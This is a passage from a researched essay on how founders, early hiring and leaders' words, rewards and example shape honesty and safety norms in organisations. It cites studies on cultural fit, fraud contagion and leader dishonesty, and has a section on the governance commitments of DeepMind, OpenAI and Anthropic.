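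New chief executives made little lasting difference to firms' scores. Scores moved in the first two years after a firm dismissed its chief executive for poor performance, then moved back in the third. Firms tended to appoint people whose family background suggested values like the firm's, and appointees who seemed a poor match were more likely to leave within three years. This may partly explain why the changes did not last.

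#### What the scores can show about founders

The scores might show only that companies keep the same way of talking to investors. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis with more than four million employee reviews from Glassdoor. In the reviews, differences between firms explained 93% of the variation that the model could account for. This makes it much more likely that firms differ in lasting ways beyond how they talk to investors.

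Whether honesty persists is less clear, because a firm could become less honest and more innovative and keep the same total score. The paper reports similar results for each value separately but doesn't print the figures. It also reports no significant change in scores after accounting frauds. Perhaps dishonest cultures persist after a fraud is exposed, or perhaps the score never detected them because the firms talked fluently about integrity.

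Lasting differences between firms also need not come from founders. A bank and a software company may differ for decades because they sell different products to different customers under different laws. Industry, year and measured features such as size and debt explained 32% of the variation in a model without separate effects for firms and chief executives. Half the firms with known dates were at least nine years old when they listed, so other people had time to shape them. The result was slightly weaker but still held among 427 firms that had listed within ten years of their founding.

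The most direct evidence on founders concerns their backgrounds. Companies scored higher on integrity if the founder's surname suggested ancestry in a country where people tend to dislike uncertainty. The same trait in other executives and directors made no significant difference to the combined score. Li and colleagues think such effects are probably causal, because a company does not select its founder. But founders select their industry and colleagues, and the scores often date from decades after the founding. Puzzlingly, companies whose founders came from more religious counties had lower integrity scores, although earlier research had linked religion to less misconduct. These findings make it plausible that founders affect integrity, but they are a poor basis for judging any particular founder.

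### What the founders of three AI labs fixed

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all said early on that advanced AI could be dangerous and tried to build some protection into their organisations. They differed in what they wrote down and who could enforce it.

#### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". The founders made their main attempt to set safety rules when they sold the company to Google in 2014. They asked Google to keep their technology out of military use and to create an ethics board.

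In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave the ethics board control over any artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) that DeepMind might build. But the agreement was confidential and Google did not publish the names of the board's members, so staff could hardly form expectations around the board.

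DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for a separate legal structure, arguing that a single company should not control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a board made up mostly of Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. Google already owned the company by then, so the founders had little to bargain with except their willingness to stay.

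#### OpenAI

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Their announcement said that not needing to make a financial return would let them focus on benefiting humanity, and promised that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work. The certificate of incorporation was more cautious and said that OpenAI would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable".

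The founders were less committed to openness in private than in public. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment, but that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Musk agreed. OpenAI published the emails in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk. There may have been good safety reasons for sharing less, but recruits who joined for the openness did not know that the founders expected it to end, which was a poor start for a norm of honesty.

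In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI was more frank, saying it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It said its main duty was to humanity, and promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The promise was unusually specific for a founding document, but it left OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualified.

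In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment, with returns to investors capped and the nonprofit in charge. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that the charter came before their financial interests. A restructuring in 2025 removed the caps. OpenAI had stopped being as open about its research before then. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety.

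#### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and made it a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This legal form protects directors who give up profit for safety but does much less to compel them to do so, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance.

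Anthropic added two stronger measures in 2023. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to elect directors. The Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework, set out the dangers that Anthropic would test for and the protections it would need before going further. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times.

*Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic also published in 2023, explained that the company generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. The company had also held back its first Claude model in 2022. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals on most common tests. Some critics accused the company of breaking a promise not to advance the frontier. The document contains no such promise, but readers understandably got that impression, and a strict honesty norm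 would have required Anthropic to correct it early.

Broad statements of purpose have lasted longest at these labs, perhaps because they rule out so little. The rights to appoint directors at OpenAI and Anthropic have also lasted, and they matter more because someone can use them. DeepMind's founders never obtained an equivalent. Three labs are too few to establish a general rule, especially since they influenced one another and shared some people. Nobody knows how they would have behaved without these measures.

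### Choices for a founder

A founder has to decide how to react the first time honesty or safety requires a sacrifice. The Zeiss case and the theory of norms both suggest that staff will remember this reaction better than any statement of values. Delaying a launch over an early fault report, and telling everyone why, is worthwhile even if the fault turns out to be minor. The evidence for this is mostly historical and theoretical, but a delay usually does little harm while the organisation is small.

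It makes sense for founders to write detailed rules of conduct after some practice, and to fix voting and appointment rights before selling control. Abbe wrote down what people at Zeiss already did, which made the rules believable. But a founder who waits twenty years to settle who can overrule the chief executive may find that investors have already settled it. DeepMind's experience supports fixing these rights before a sale, although it is only one case.

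Founders also choose how much to promise. A vague purpose is easy to keep but gives staff little to appeal to, while a specific promise can tie the organisation to a rule that later proves foolish. A reasonable compromise is to state which commitments are permanent, which are current plans, and who may change them. If OpenAI's founders had said in 2015 that they expected to publish less later, they might have lost some recruits, but those who joined would have had less reason to feel misled.

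The Stanford results support choosing a way of managing people early and keeping it. They do not show that a founder should keep a bad norm, and they give no reason to prefer the commitment model for safety. A founder who wants a close-knit company can still give staff someone outside their own team to report problems to, and can do so before the need arises. Waiting is risky because cultures are slow to change, as Uber's new chief executive found after Travis Kalanick left.

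Finally, a founder has to decide how long to stay. *Set in Stone* suggests that imprints fade faster without their founders, but a founder who stays may protect bad habits as well as good ones. *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* suggests that founders may be too attached to the way things are, or that they may be the only people able to bring together what a major change requires. A founder who intends to leave can follow Abbe's example with Fischer and spend years teaching a successor how to decide, including in cases that the rules do not cover.

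## Hiring early staff and passing norms on to newcomers

A founder can teach norms in person only while the organisation is small. After that, most recruits learn how people behave there from the colleagues they work beside, who at first are usually early staff. They interview later applicants, train those who join (as August Löber did at Zeiss), and often become their managers.

Suppose the fifth employee at the invented rocket company logs every failed test the day it happens, while the sixth fills in the log from memory at the end of the week. Recruits who train with the fifth employee will take prompt logging for granted, and those who train with the sixth will think the log is a formality, even if neither group hears what the founder thinks about test logs. Many founders leave such things to chance. Nearly half of the companies in the Stanford study of start-ups let their employees shape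 the culture, according to the Benton Institute.

### Attraction, selection and attrition

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that an organisation's behaviour depends mainly on the kinds of people in it. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarises his argument as a cycle. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them (attraction). Employers choose applicants who resemble the existing staff (selection, which has a broader meaning elsewhere in this subject). People who turn out not to fit then leave (attrition). Founders start the cycle, because their goals attract the first applicants and they decide whom to hire.

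If Schneider was right, staff should become more alike over time and develop shared blind spots, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the rocket company's first ten engineers all trust computer simulations more than physical tests. They will tend to hire people who agree, and an engineer who wants more physical tests will either not apply or get tired of losing the argument and leave. Ten years later, nobody at the company holds that view, without anyone having suppressed it. Attrition can weaken honesty norms in the same way if the people who object to misconduct resign, as many early staff did at Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Li and colleagues suggest that selection and attrition help to explain why founding imprints last.

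The evidence that colleagues become more alike over time is mixed. Schneider, Smith and colleagues, in *Personality and organizations*, compared about 13,000 managers at 142 US organisations. Managers' organisations accounted for 24% of the variation in their personality scores, or 16% after allowing for industry. This shows that average scores differ between organisations, but colleagues can still vary a great deal around each average.

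*Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* looked at both questions, using 2,745 managers from 165 organisations in 30 European countries. Average personalities again differed between organisations, but agreement between managers' profiles was only 10–39% within organisations, compared with 56–68% within countries. Occupation may also explain some of the similarity that people notice at work. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, 2025) found, using German data from 2005 to 2017, that people with similar personalities join similar occupations.

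Following the same firms over time is a better test of a theory about change. Fox School of Business (2018) describes a study that followed three South Korean companies, in manufacturing, banking and pharmaceuticals. Their staff became more alike, mostly in how extraverted they were, and the employers' choice of applicants contributed more than who applied or who left. If that holds elsewhere, hiring decisions have more effect on how similar staff become than recruitment advertising or resignations do.

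All these studies measured personality, which is a poor guide to whether staff share the same blind spots. A company can employ a good mix of introverts and extraverts who all believe in the same faulty design.

Similarity within a team may also have benefits, at least early on. *Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams*, a study of 1,125 US start-ups, found that founders tend to choose partners who share their politics, and that politically mixed teams were more likely to shut down. Mixed teams may have had other disadvantages, but a founder who hires people for their differing views will probably spend more time settling arguments.

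### How newcomers adapt

Schneider's account leaves out the possibility that people change after they join. In *Enculturation Trajectories*, Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) tracked such changes by analysing 10.24 million emails that 601 employees of a US technology company sent each other between 2009 and 2014.

They sorted the words in these emails into 64 categories, such as swearing, negation and pronouns. These categories mostly capture style, so two engineers would not score as similar merely because they were discussing the same fault. For each employee and month, the researchers calculated what share of the words fell into each category in the emails the person sent (*O*) and in those they received (*I*). They then defined cultural fit as

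fit = −log JS(*O*‖*I*), where JS(*O*‖*I*) = ½KL(*O*‖*M*) + ½KL(*I*‖*M*) and *M* = ½(*O* + *I*).

KL(*O*‖*M*) is the sum, over all categories, of *O* × log₂(*O*/*M*), and measures how far the person's word shares are from the average of the two sets. JS is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and one when they have no categories in common. Someone who swears about as much as their colleagues therefore has a better fit than someone who stays formal while everyone else swears.

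New employees started below the company's average fit and typically reached it by the end of their first year. Fit also predicted promotion and dismissal. Ordinary staff with very high fit (the 95th percentile) had an estimated 48% chance of promotion to manager within three years, 2.7 times the chance for those with very low fit (the 5th percentile). Employees with very low fit had a 46% chance of being dismissed within three years, four times the chance for those with median fit.

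Adapting quickly seemed to matter at least as much as fitting in from the start. Newcomers who began with a poor fit but adapted fast in their first six months were less likely to lose their jobs than those who began with a good fit but failed to adapt. Among people who later resigned, fit rose like everyone else's until about halfway through their time at the company, then fell. A manager who notices a previously engaged engineer withdrawing might do well to ask why before the engineer resigns.

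People can write like their colleagues without sharing their standards of honesty, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that some people put on a facade. The study also covers only one company, and its main analysis of departures includes just 68 dismissals and 56 resignations. Ability may explain both why some people adapt faster and why they are promoted. But if the pattern is common, companies tend to promote people who conform to their norms, whether those norms are good or bad. Where staff keep quiet about faults, the people who become managers will tend to be those who learned to keep quiet. A founder should therefore be suspicious when a manager wants to dismiss someone for "poor fit" soon after that person reported a problem.

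### Norms that arrive from other organisations

Newcomers bring norms with them too. In *Cultural Spawning*, Ahn and Greve (2025) used employee reviews on Glassdoor to compare the cultures of US technology start-ups with those of the companies their founders had left. Founders carried over parts of the old company's culture, and carried over more if they had worked there longer, if the culture was unusual, or if its elements fitted together well.

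*Agreeing to Be Different* found that when co-founders from different employers reconcile the norms they bring, they tend to settle on a more typical culture, especially if they have similar power. A founder who wants an unusual norm, such as telling customers about every fault, therefore probably can't rely on reaching it through compromise with colleagues from ordinary firms.

Bad norms can spread in the same way. After regulators expelled the US brokerage Stratton Oakmont for fraud, many of its advisers moved to other firms, and some of their new colleagues soon began committing similar frauds. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) describe this case in an early draft of *Is Fraud Contagious?*, but note that dishonest advisers may seek out firms that tolerate dishonesty, in which case their colleagues would have misbehaved anyway.

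They avoided this problem by studying mergers, which gave advisers new colleagues they had not chosen. In the published version, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) explain the method with an invented example. Two firms merge, each with branches in Atlanta and Boston. The buyer's advisers have clean records in both cities, as do the other firm's Boston advisers, but the other firm's Atlanta advisers have a history of misconduct. After the merger, only the buyer's Atlanta advisers share an office with people who have bad records. Comparing them with the buyer's Boston advisers removes the effect of anything common to the whole firm, including its reasons for merging.

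Advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct after a merger if their new colleagues had a history of it. Misconduct here means customer complaints that were neither withdrawn nor dismissed, mostly about matters such as unauthorised trading or misleading statements. The draft, which covered 483 mergers, reported an increase of 38%. It also found that 1.80% of advisers committed misconduct in the three years after a merger, so an increase of this size would raise a typical adviser's risk to about 2.5%. Most advisers who joined colleagues with a history of misconduct either did not commit it themselves or were not caught.

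Several checks make it likely that colleagues caused the increase. In 5,000 simulations that randomly reassigned advisers to branches of their own firm, no effect was as large as the real one. The result also held when comparing branches of the same firm in the same county. Supervisors with bad records did not explain it, so the influence seems to have come from ordinary colleagues. This influence was somewhat stronger between people of similar age or the same ethnicity, and when the new colleagues came from the larger of the two branches, though the evidence for these differences is weaker.

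The study cannot show whether advisers absorbed a norm or just learned techniques and found out that misconduct paid. In a summary for managers published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers say that honest colleagues rarely reform dishonest ones and that bad behaviour seems easier to learn than good. So a founder should not hire a talented person with a record of dishonesty in the hope that honest colleagues will change them. Founders should take particular care when hiring or buying a whole team, because its members arrive with shared habits and can outnumber the staff they join.

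### How growth dilutes the founding group

Suppose an organisation grows by a fraction *g* each year, and a fraction *q* of the founding group leaves each year. After *n* years, (1 − *q*)ⁿ of the founding group remains, while the total staff has grown by a factor of (1 + *g*)ⁿ. The founding group's share of the staff is therefore

((1 − *q*)/(1 + *g*))ⁿ.

If a company of 20 people doubles every year and loses 10% of its remaining original staff each year, after three years it will have 160 staff, of whom about 15, or 9%, will be originals. That share is (0.9/2)³. The table shows other growth rates with the same departure rate. The last column shows the share of staff who joined within the past year, assuming newcomers leave at the same rate as the original staff.

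| Yearly growth | Founding group after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | Staff in their first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 72% | 52% | 37% | 19% | 28% |
| 50% | 60% | 36% | 22% | 8% | 40% |
| 100% | 45% | 20% | 9% | 2% | 55% |
| 200% | 30% | 9% | 3% | 0.2% | 70% |

Growth usually reduces the original staff's share of the workforce much more than departures do. If the company that doubles every year kept all its original staff, their share after three years would rise only from 9% to 12.5%. If it instead grew by 50% a year and people kept leaving at the same rate, their share would be 22%.

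A norm can spread well beyond the people who began it, even in a fast-growing company, if the company chooses and teaches recruits well enough. Suppose everyone in the founding group holds a norm, staff numbers double each year, and a tenth of existing staff leave each year, so that recruits make up 55% of staff at the end of each year. If the norm is half as common among recruits as among the staff they join, the share of staff who hold it is multiplied each year by 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5, or 0.725, and falls to 38% after three years. If the norm is 90% as common among recruits, the share is still 84% after three years.

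Fast growth makes both harder. A company that doubles in a year has about 1.2 newcomers for each person who has been there longer, compared with 0.4 at 25% growth. Newcomers at the company that Srivastava and colleagues studied took about a year to reach average fit. If that is typical, more than half the staff of a company that doubles every year are still learning how it works, and many are learning from each other.

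#### Hiring speed and the choice of managers

A founder can use this arithmetic to limit hiring. To keep the share of staff in their first year below *h*, growth has to stay below (1 − *q*)/(1 − *h*) − 1. If 10% of staff leave each year and the limit is one-third, the company can grow by no more than 35% a year. No research shows that one-third is the right limit, but a founder who chooses a figure in advance will at least notice when the company is about to exceed it. If faster growth is unavoidable, it helps to spread recruits among experienced teams, since newcomers in a department of their own have no experienced colleagues to copy.

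Making early staff managers can offset much of the dilution. If the company of 160 has one manager for every eight people, its 15 remaining original employees could fill three-quarters of the 20 management jobs, despite being only 9% of the staff. Most recruits would then have a boss who knew the early norms.

Long service is a poor reason to promote someone, though. Some early staff manage people badly, some picked up bad habits when the company was small and informal, and some own so many shares that they have a reason to keep quiet about problems. It makes more sense to promote someone who has admitted a costly mistake or given their boss unwelcome news, even if that person joined later.

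### How large a minority can change a norm

Dilution would matter less if a small group could hold out against the majority and eventually win it over. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large such a group has to be. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs and each typed a name for the same pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Each group soon agreed on a name.

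The researchers then added people who were working for them and who always used the same new name. In the five groups where this committed minority made up less than 25% of the group, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it made up 25% or more, it won over between 72% and 100% of the others. In one pair of groups, a single extra person in the minority made the difference between failure and success.

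A minority can win because people judge what is normal from limited experience. In the researchers' model, each person remembers about 12 recent meetings and uses whichever name was more common in them. If a quarter of the group uses the new name, a person has about a 1.4% chance of encountering it in more than half of 12 random meetings. Anyone who does so switches, which makes the new name slightly more common and can lead others to switch too. If only 15% use the new name, the chance is about 20 times smaller, and the few who switch soon switch back.

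The 25% figure does not apply directly to a company, and Centola and colleagues warn that it is not universal. In their model, the threshold rises when people remember more of their past encounters. Earlier theoretical estimates were as low as 10%, while studies of women in corporate leadership suggested 30% or even 40%.

The experiment also left out much of what makes safety norms hard to change. Participants all had equal power, whereas a chief executive can punish a minority or make it much more persuasive. Any participant could meet any other, as Centola and colleagues explain in their supplementary material, but a company's test engineers may hardly ever meet its sales staff. Most importantly, nobody cared which name won. Participants gained by matching each other, whereas an engineer who reports a fault may lose a bonus even if everyone else reports faults too. A minority is unlikely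 to establish a norm if the company keeps punishing people who follow it.

A founding group can also keep control of a norm after it falls below a quarter of the staff. The norm is already established, and newcomers can displace it in this way only if enough of them push for the same alternative. A large team from one former employer is more likely to do that than a varied intake. Someone trying to improve a bad norm would therefore do better to put the reformers together in one team. Four people who always report faults could change a team of 12, but might make no difference if they were scattered across a company of 400.

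### Interviewing for values

Since employers' choices seem to matter so much, some organisations interview applicants about values as well as skills. Anthropic has done so "since day one", its co-founder and president Daniela Amodei says in Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024). Amodei, who earlier led recruiting at the payments company Stripe, advises founders to write down their values as early as possible, with examples of each in practice, and to check that staff would act differently because of them. She says interviewers should then assess specific qualities as objectively as they can, because otherwise they may hire people for being "sort of like me".

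This advice is sensible and addresses the bias Schneider described. Amodei also says the interview has helped Anthropic explain itself to candidates, which may lead some unsuitable people to withdraw. But that is a co-founder's impression, and it does not show that people who pass are more honest or careful than those who fail.

One objection is that such interviews select for agreement. Staff at an AI lab may struggle to tell an applicant who is careless about safety from one who is careful but thinks the lab's views on AI are wrong. If they reject both, the lab loses the people most likely to notice that it is mistaken. Bain Capital Ventures writes that Anthropic wants its staff to share its values while leaving room for disagreement. In 2026, several Anthropic employees publicly endorsed Jacob Coxon's criticism of the company's safety practices, so its screening has not removed all dissent.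 But outsiders can't tell how many potential critics it turned away.

Another objection is that the interviews select for skill at interviews. Anthropic publishes its values, so any applicant can prepare suitable stories about them, and a dishonest applicant is more willing to invent some. The email study also gives some reason for doubt, because the company strongly emphasised hiring for cultural fit, yet its newcomers varied widely in how well they fitted at first. Perhaps its interviewers were poor judges, or perhaps they were assessing values that do not show up in writing style.

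An interviewer can reduce both problems by asking about conduct rather than opinions. "Do you care about safety?" has only one acceptable answer. Applicants will find it harder to invent a detailed account of a time when they delayed something for safety reasons, who objected and what the consequences were, especially if the interviewer then asks a former colleague about it. Asking applicants to criticise one of the organisation's decisions also tests the interviewers, because it shows whether they can give a good score to someone who disagrees with them.

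An organisation that keeps its interview scores can check whether the interview works. After two years, it could compare each recruit's score with what they did when a mistake or an unwelcome test result came up. If high scorers were no more likely than low scorers to report these problems, the interview is probably measuring something else. The comparison leaves out rejected applicants, so an organisation that hires enough people could occasionally take on someone with strong references and a middling score.

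## What leaders say, reward and do

Recruits learn most norms from the colleagues they work beside, but everyone watches the people who control pay and promotion. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein drew up a well-known list of the ways in which leaders establish a culture, often without meaning to. *Embedding Mechanisms* reproduces the 2010 version, which has six primary means. All six can strengthen or weaken norms on honesty and safety:

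- What leaders regularly pay attention to, measure and control. On the day in 2010 when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, BP executives were on board to present its workers with an award for their low injury rate, as Michaels (2024), in *How Workplace Safety Improves Performance*, recalls.
- How leaders react to critical incidents and crises. If a chief executive's first question after a failed launch is who signed the test report, engineers will learn to keep their names off test reports.
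- How leaders allocate resources. The chemical company DuPont let its safety programme deteriorate while investors pressed it to cut costs, according to Michaels, who ran OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, at the time. A leak of toxic gas at its plant in LaPorte, Texas, killed a worker and three colleagues who rushed in to help.
- Deliberate role modelling, teaching and coaching. A founder who tells investors about a failed test, with the test engineers in the room, shows them how to deliver bad news. If staff see a chief executive mislead the board, as former OpenAI directors accused Sam Altman of doing, they learn the opposite.
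- How leaders allocate rewards and status. Some companies pay managers bonuses for low injury rates. Michaels writes that OSHA saw many managers use their authority to discourage injured workers from reporting.
- How leaders recruit, select, promote and "excommunicate" people. Promoting a manager who reported a costly fault will persuade more staff than a poster about speaking up.

Schein counted formal statements of values among six secondary means, which he thought supported a culture only if they were consistent with the primary ones. According to a 2017 NDU Press article that applies his list to the US military, subordinates become confused about what their boss values when these signals conflict with the boss's stated vision. This confusion is bad for safety because an engineer who can't predict the boss's reaction has a reason to keep quiet.

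In *How Leaders Embed and Transmit Culture*, Schein writes that a leader's assumptions become shared as the organisation succeeds, until newcomers take them for granted. If that success came from luck, one of those assumptions may be that the organisation's risks are acceptable.

Schein's list is a good guide to where to look, but it does not show how much difference leaders make.

### Experiments on leaders and lying

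In a laboratory experiment published in 2017, d'Adda and colleagues tested whether leaders affect other people's honesty. Participants first rolled a die in private and reported the result, with a financial incentive to exaggerate. The researchers could not prove that a particular person had lied, but they could identify who probably had. The chance of rolling two sixes in a row is only 1 in 36, for example, so someone who keeps reporting high numbers is probably lying.

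The researchers then formed four-person firms and randomly picked a leader for each. Exaggerated reports earned a firm more money but imposed a cost on all the firms, much as fraud by one company can damage trust in a whole industry. In the first experiment, the firms also competed with each other. The researchers varied whether leaders could make prominent statements to their group and whether they could allocate bonuses.

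In their model, a worker exaggerates if the expected gain in pay outweighs the psychological discomfort of lying. The incentives the leader sets affect the gain, and the leader's statements affect the discomfort.

Suppose an engineer at the invented rocket company could raise the chance of getting a $4,000 bonus from 20% to 70% by recording a failed test as a pass. The expected gain is $2,000 (0.5 × $4,000). If lying would trouble the engineer as much as losing $3,000, the engineer will record the failure. A leader could change that decision by doubling the bonus, which raises the expected gain to $4,000, or by remarking that everyone tidies up their test results, which might make lying trouble the engineer only as much as losing $1,500. By the same logic, a speech about honesty may achieve little if a large bonus still depends on good results.

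The statements leaders made and the incentives they offered both affected how honestly the other members of their firms reported. Leaders who had probably lied in the first stage were more likely to use these tools to encourage lying, and their firms misreported more. Leaders were assigned at random, so a firm's existing dishonesty cannot explain this result. d'Adda and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern in a second experiment without direct competition. Competition may have made lying more profitable, or easier for leaders to justify.

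These firms existed only for a laboratory session and had no established customs, which makes them more like a new start-up than an old manufacturer. This may partly explain why leaders mattered so much in the laboratory, while individual chief executives had so little measured effect on the culture scores of listed companies.

#### Leaders who avoid the honest option

Amore, Garofalo and Guerra (2023), in *How leaders influence (un)ethical behaviors within organizations*, gave leaders a chance to remove the temptation to lie. Participants could have their results reported automatically or report the results themselves, which allowed them to inflate their earnings without detection. A company makes a similar choice when it decides whether test equipment sends results straight to a shared log or engineers type them in.

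Leaders' examples influenced workers for better and for worse. Workers were more likely to choose automatic reporting if their leader had voluntarily chosen it and could punish them. Even workers who still reported their own results tended to cheat less under such a leader. But most leaders did not choose automatic reporting, and those who reported their own results often punished workers who chose the automatic method.

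An organisation should be wary of letting leaders decide how closely their own figures are checked. If a board makes automatic records compulsory for everyone, including the chief executive, honest reporting depends less on the character of whoever holds the job.

#### Who wants to lead

Random selection is useful in an experiment, but real leaders usually want the job. Grosch, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Gender differences in dishonesty when leaders make decisions*, studied how wanting to lead affects honesty. Participants pressed a button to roll an on-screen die, then reported what they were owed. A roll of one to five paid €3 times the number, and a six paid nothing. Honest reporting would earn €7.50 on average, while a liar could claim €15 every time. Unlike d'Adda and colleagues, these researchers recorded the true rolls, so they knew exactly who had lied.

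Participants first made a report for themselves, then a second one as a team leader, which also determined the pay of two other people. In one version they could say whether they wanted to lead, and in another, leaders were chosen at random. Men who had lied for their own benefit were more likely to apply to lead, and they tended to lie again for the team. Women showed no such link.

Women lied less than men when only their own pay was at stake. When participants applied to lead, women lied more often as leaders, and the gender gap was no longer statistically significant. A follow-up study suggested that women leaders lied when they expected most of their team to lie too. When leaders were chosen at random, women's dishonesty did not rise significantly. This is limited evidence that applying made the difference, because one effect can be statistically significant and another not even when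 they are similar in size.

If the finding about men holds outside the laboratory, organisations that choose leaders from volunteers will get more dishonest leaders than if they chose at random. d'Adda and colleagues' results suggest that those leaders will encourage others to lie. Nobody has shown that this happens in companies, where candidates have reputations and boards can check references. The possibility is still a good reason to ask a candidate's former staff about their honesty, and to consider people who did not put themselves forward.

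### From the chief executive to the shop floor

Studies of safety rely on surveys because researchers cannot randomly assign chief executives to factories and count the injuries. Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr (2016), in *Safety in the C-Suite*, surveyed 229 senior managers, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 frontline employees at 54 organisations in Saskatchewan, Canada. According to Tucker and Germain (2017), in *New Research*, the organisations had between 15 and 3,085 employees, and 43% were in the public sector.

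Tucker and colleagues asked senior managers, supervisors and frontline employees about the level of the organisation each group was best placed to see. Where senior managers said the chief executive put safety first, supervisors tended to report that the organisation did too. In those organisations, frontline employees reported more support for safety from their supervisors, and employees who had this support reported fewer injuries. The chief executive therefore seems to influence injuries indirectly, through senior managers and then supervisors.

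This makes sense because a welder may never meet the chief executive but sees a supervisor every day. It also means a careful chief executive can fail if one layer of managers does not pass the priority on. At the rocket company, the chief executive might tell the vice-presidents to take all the time they need for tests, but a vice-president worried about the schedule might tell supervisors to hurry.

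*Leading to Safety* (Tucker, 2016) gives further results from the wider project, which surveyed nearly 13,000 people at 102 organisations between 2012 and 2015. The table shows how each quality in the first column correlates with lost-time injuries (those serious enough to keep someone off work) and with following safety rules. Employees reported both outcomes. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative figure for injuries means that organisations with more of that quality tended to have fewer injuries.

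| What people rated | Who rated it | Injuries in the same survey | Injuries a year later | Following rules a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's general ethical conduct | Senior managers | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| Chief executive's commitment to safety | Senior managers | −0.33 | −0.35 | 0.53 |
| Whether senior managers' performance reviews cover safety | Senior managers | −0.18 | −0.42 | 0.57 |
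| Top managers' commitment to safety | Employees | −0.54 | −0.33 | 0.56 |
| Supervisors' commitment to safety | Employees | −0.47 | −0.24 | 0.59 |

In the first two rows, chief executives whom senior managers considered ethical in general did not have safer organisations, but those committed to safety did. The questions may explain part of the difference. The ethics questions required broad judgements, such as whether the chief executive makes "fair and balanced decisions". The safety questions were about more specific conduct, such as whether the chief executive insists on regular inspections, considers safety when setting schedules, and gives safety staff the power they need.

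Tucker argues that ethical leadership may still matter indirectly, by making chief executives more committed to safety. But the same senior managers rated both qualities, so those who liked the chief executive may have given high marks on both. In a separate analysis, including safety in senior managers' performance reviews seemed to make up for a less ethical chief executive. If so, a board can improve safety without replacing the chief executive.

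The sample probably leaned towards organisations that already cared about safety. Most of the chief executives in the later surveys had signed a public safety pledge, and when the researchers posted about 1,000 invitations to organisations that had not, only 1% responded. The figures for a year later come from at most 31 organisations, so a correlation of −0.35 is consistent with a true value between about −0.6 and zero. Across the whole project, chief executives' commitment was not significantly linked to minor injuries.

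### When the same people rate the leader and the result

When employees rate both their leader and their colleagues in a survey, the two ratings can be correlated even if the leader has no effect on anyone. Suppose each rating reflects both actual behaviour and the employee's mood about the job. If leaders' behaviour is unrelated to colleagues' behaviour, and mood accounts for 30% of the variation in each rating, the two ratings will have a correlation of 0.30.

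Tucker's data suggest that the choice of rater matters a lot. Employees reported whether safety counted in supervisors' performance reviews and in their own, and the two answers had a correlation of 0.96 across organisations. Chief executives and senior managers both reported whether it counted in senior managers' reviews, but their answers had a correlation of only 0.38.

In the table, employees' ratings of managers had a much weaker link with injuries a year later than with injuries in the same survey, so mood may have inflated the same-survey link. Senior managers' ratings of the chief executive predicted injuries about equally well in both cases. The samples are too small to support a firm conclusion, but this is a reason to trust the results from senior managers' ratings more.

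The study of 54 organisations avoids the problem at most steps because different groups rated different levels. At the last step, however, the same employees rated their supervisor's support and reported their own injuries, so being injured may have led some employees to rate their supervisor lower.

Averaging the ratings of many colleagues also reduces the effect of any one person's mood. *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes* (Geczik, Lee and colleagues, 2024) did this with surveys of 22,719 people at 275 US fire departments in 2017 and 2018. Each extra point out of 100 for management's commitment to safety was associated with 2% lower odds of injury, and each extra point for supervisors' support with 5% lower odds. For a ten-point difference, the odds were about 18% and 40% lower. These results again suggest that supervisors matter more to injuries than distant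 managers do. But the departments volunteered, and because the survey measured ratings and injuries at the same time, a run of injuries may have lowered the ratings.

Two findings have the strongest support. The laboratory experiments show that leaders can make other people more or less honest, at least in new groups and when the stakes are small. The surveys that use different raters make it likely, though not certain, that a chief executive's visible commitment to safety reduces serious injuries. The broader claim that ethical leaders produce ethical organisations has much less support, because it rests mainly on surveys in which the same person rated both the leader and the outcome.

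### Paul O'Neill at Alcoa

Paul O'Neill, who ran the American aluminium company Alcoa from 1987 to 1999, is the usual example of a chief executive who put safety first. According to Michaels, he set a goal of zero injuries at every plant when the company was struggling with both profits and safety. The reasoning was that managers could eliminate injuries only by understanding and controlling their manufacturing process, which would also improve quality and lower costs.

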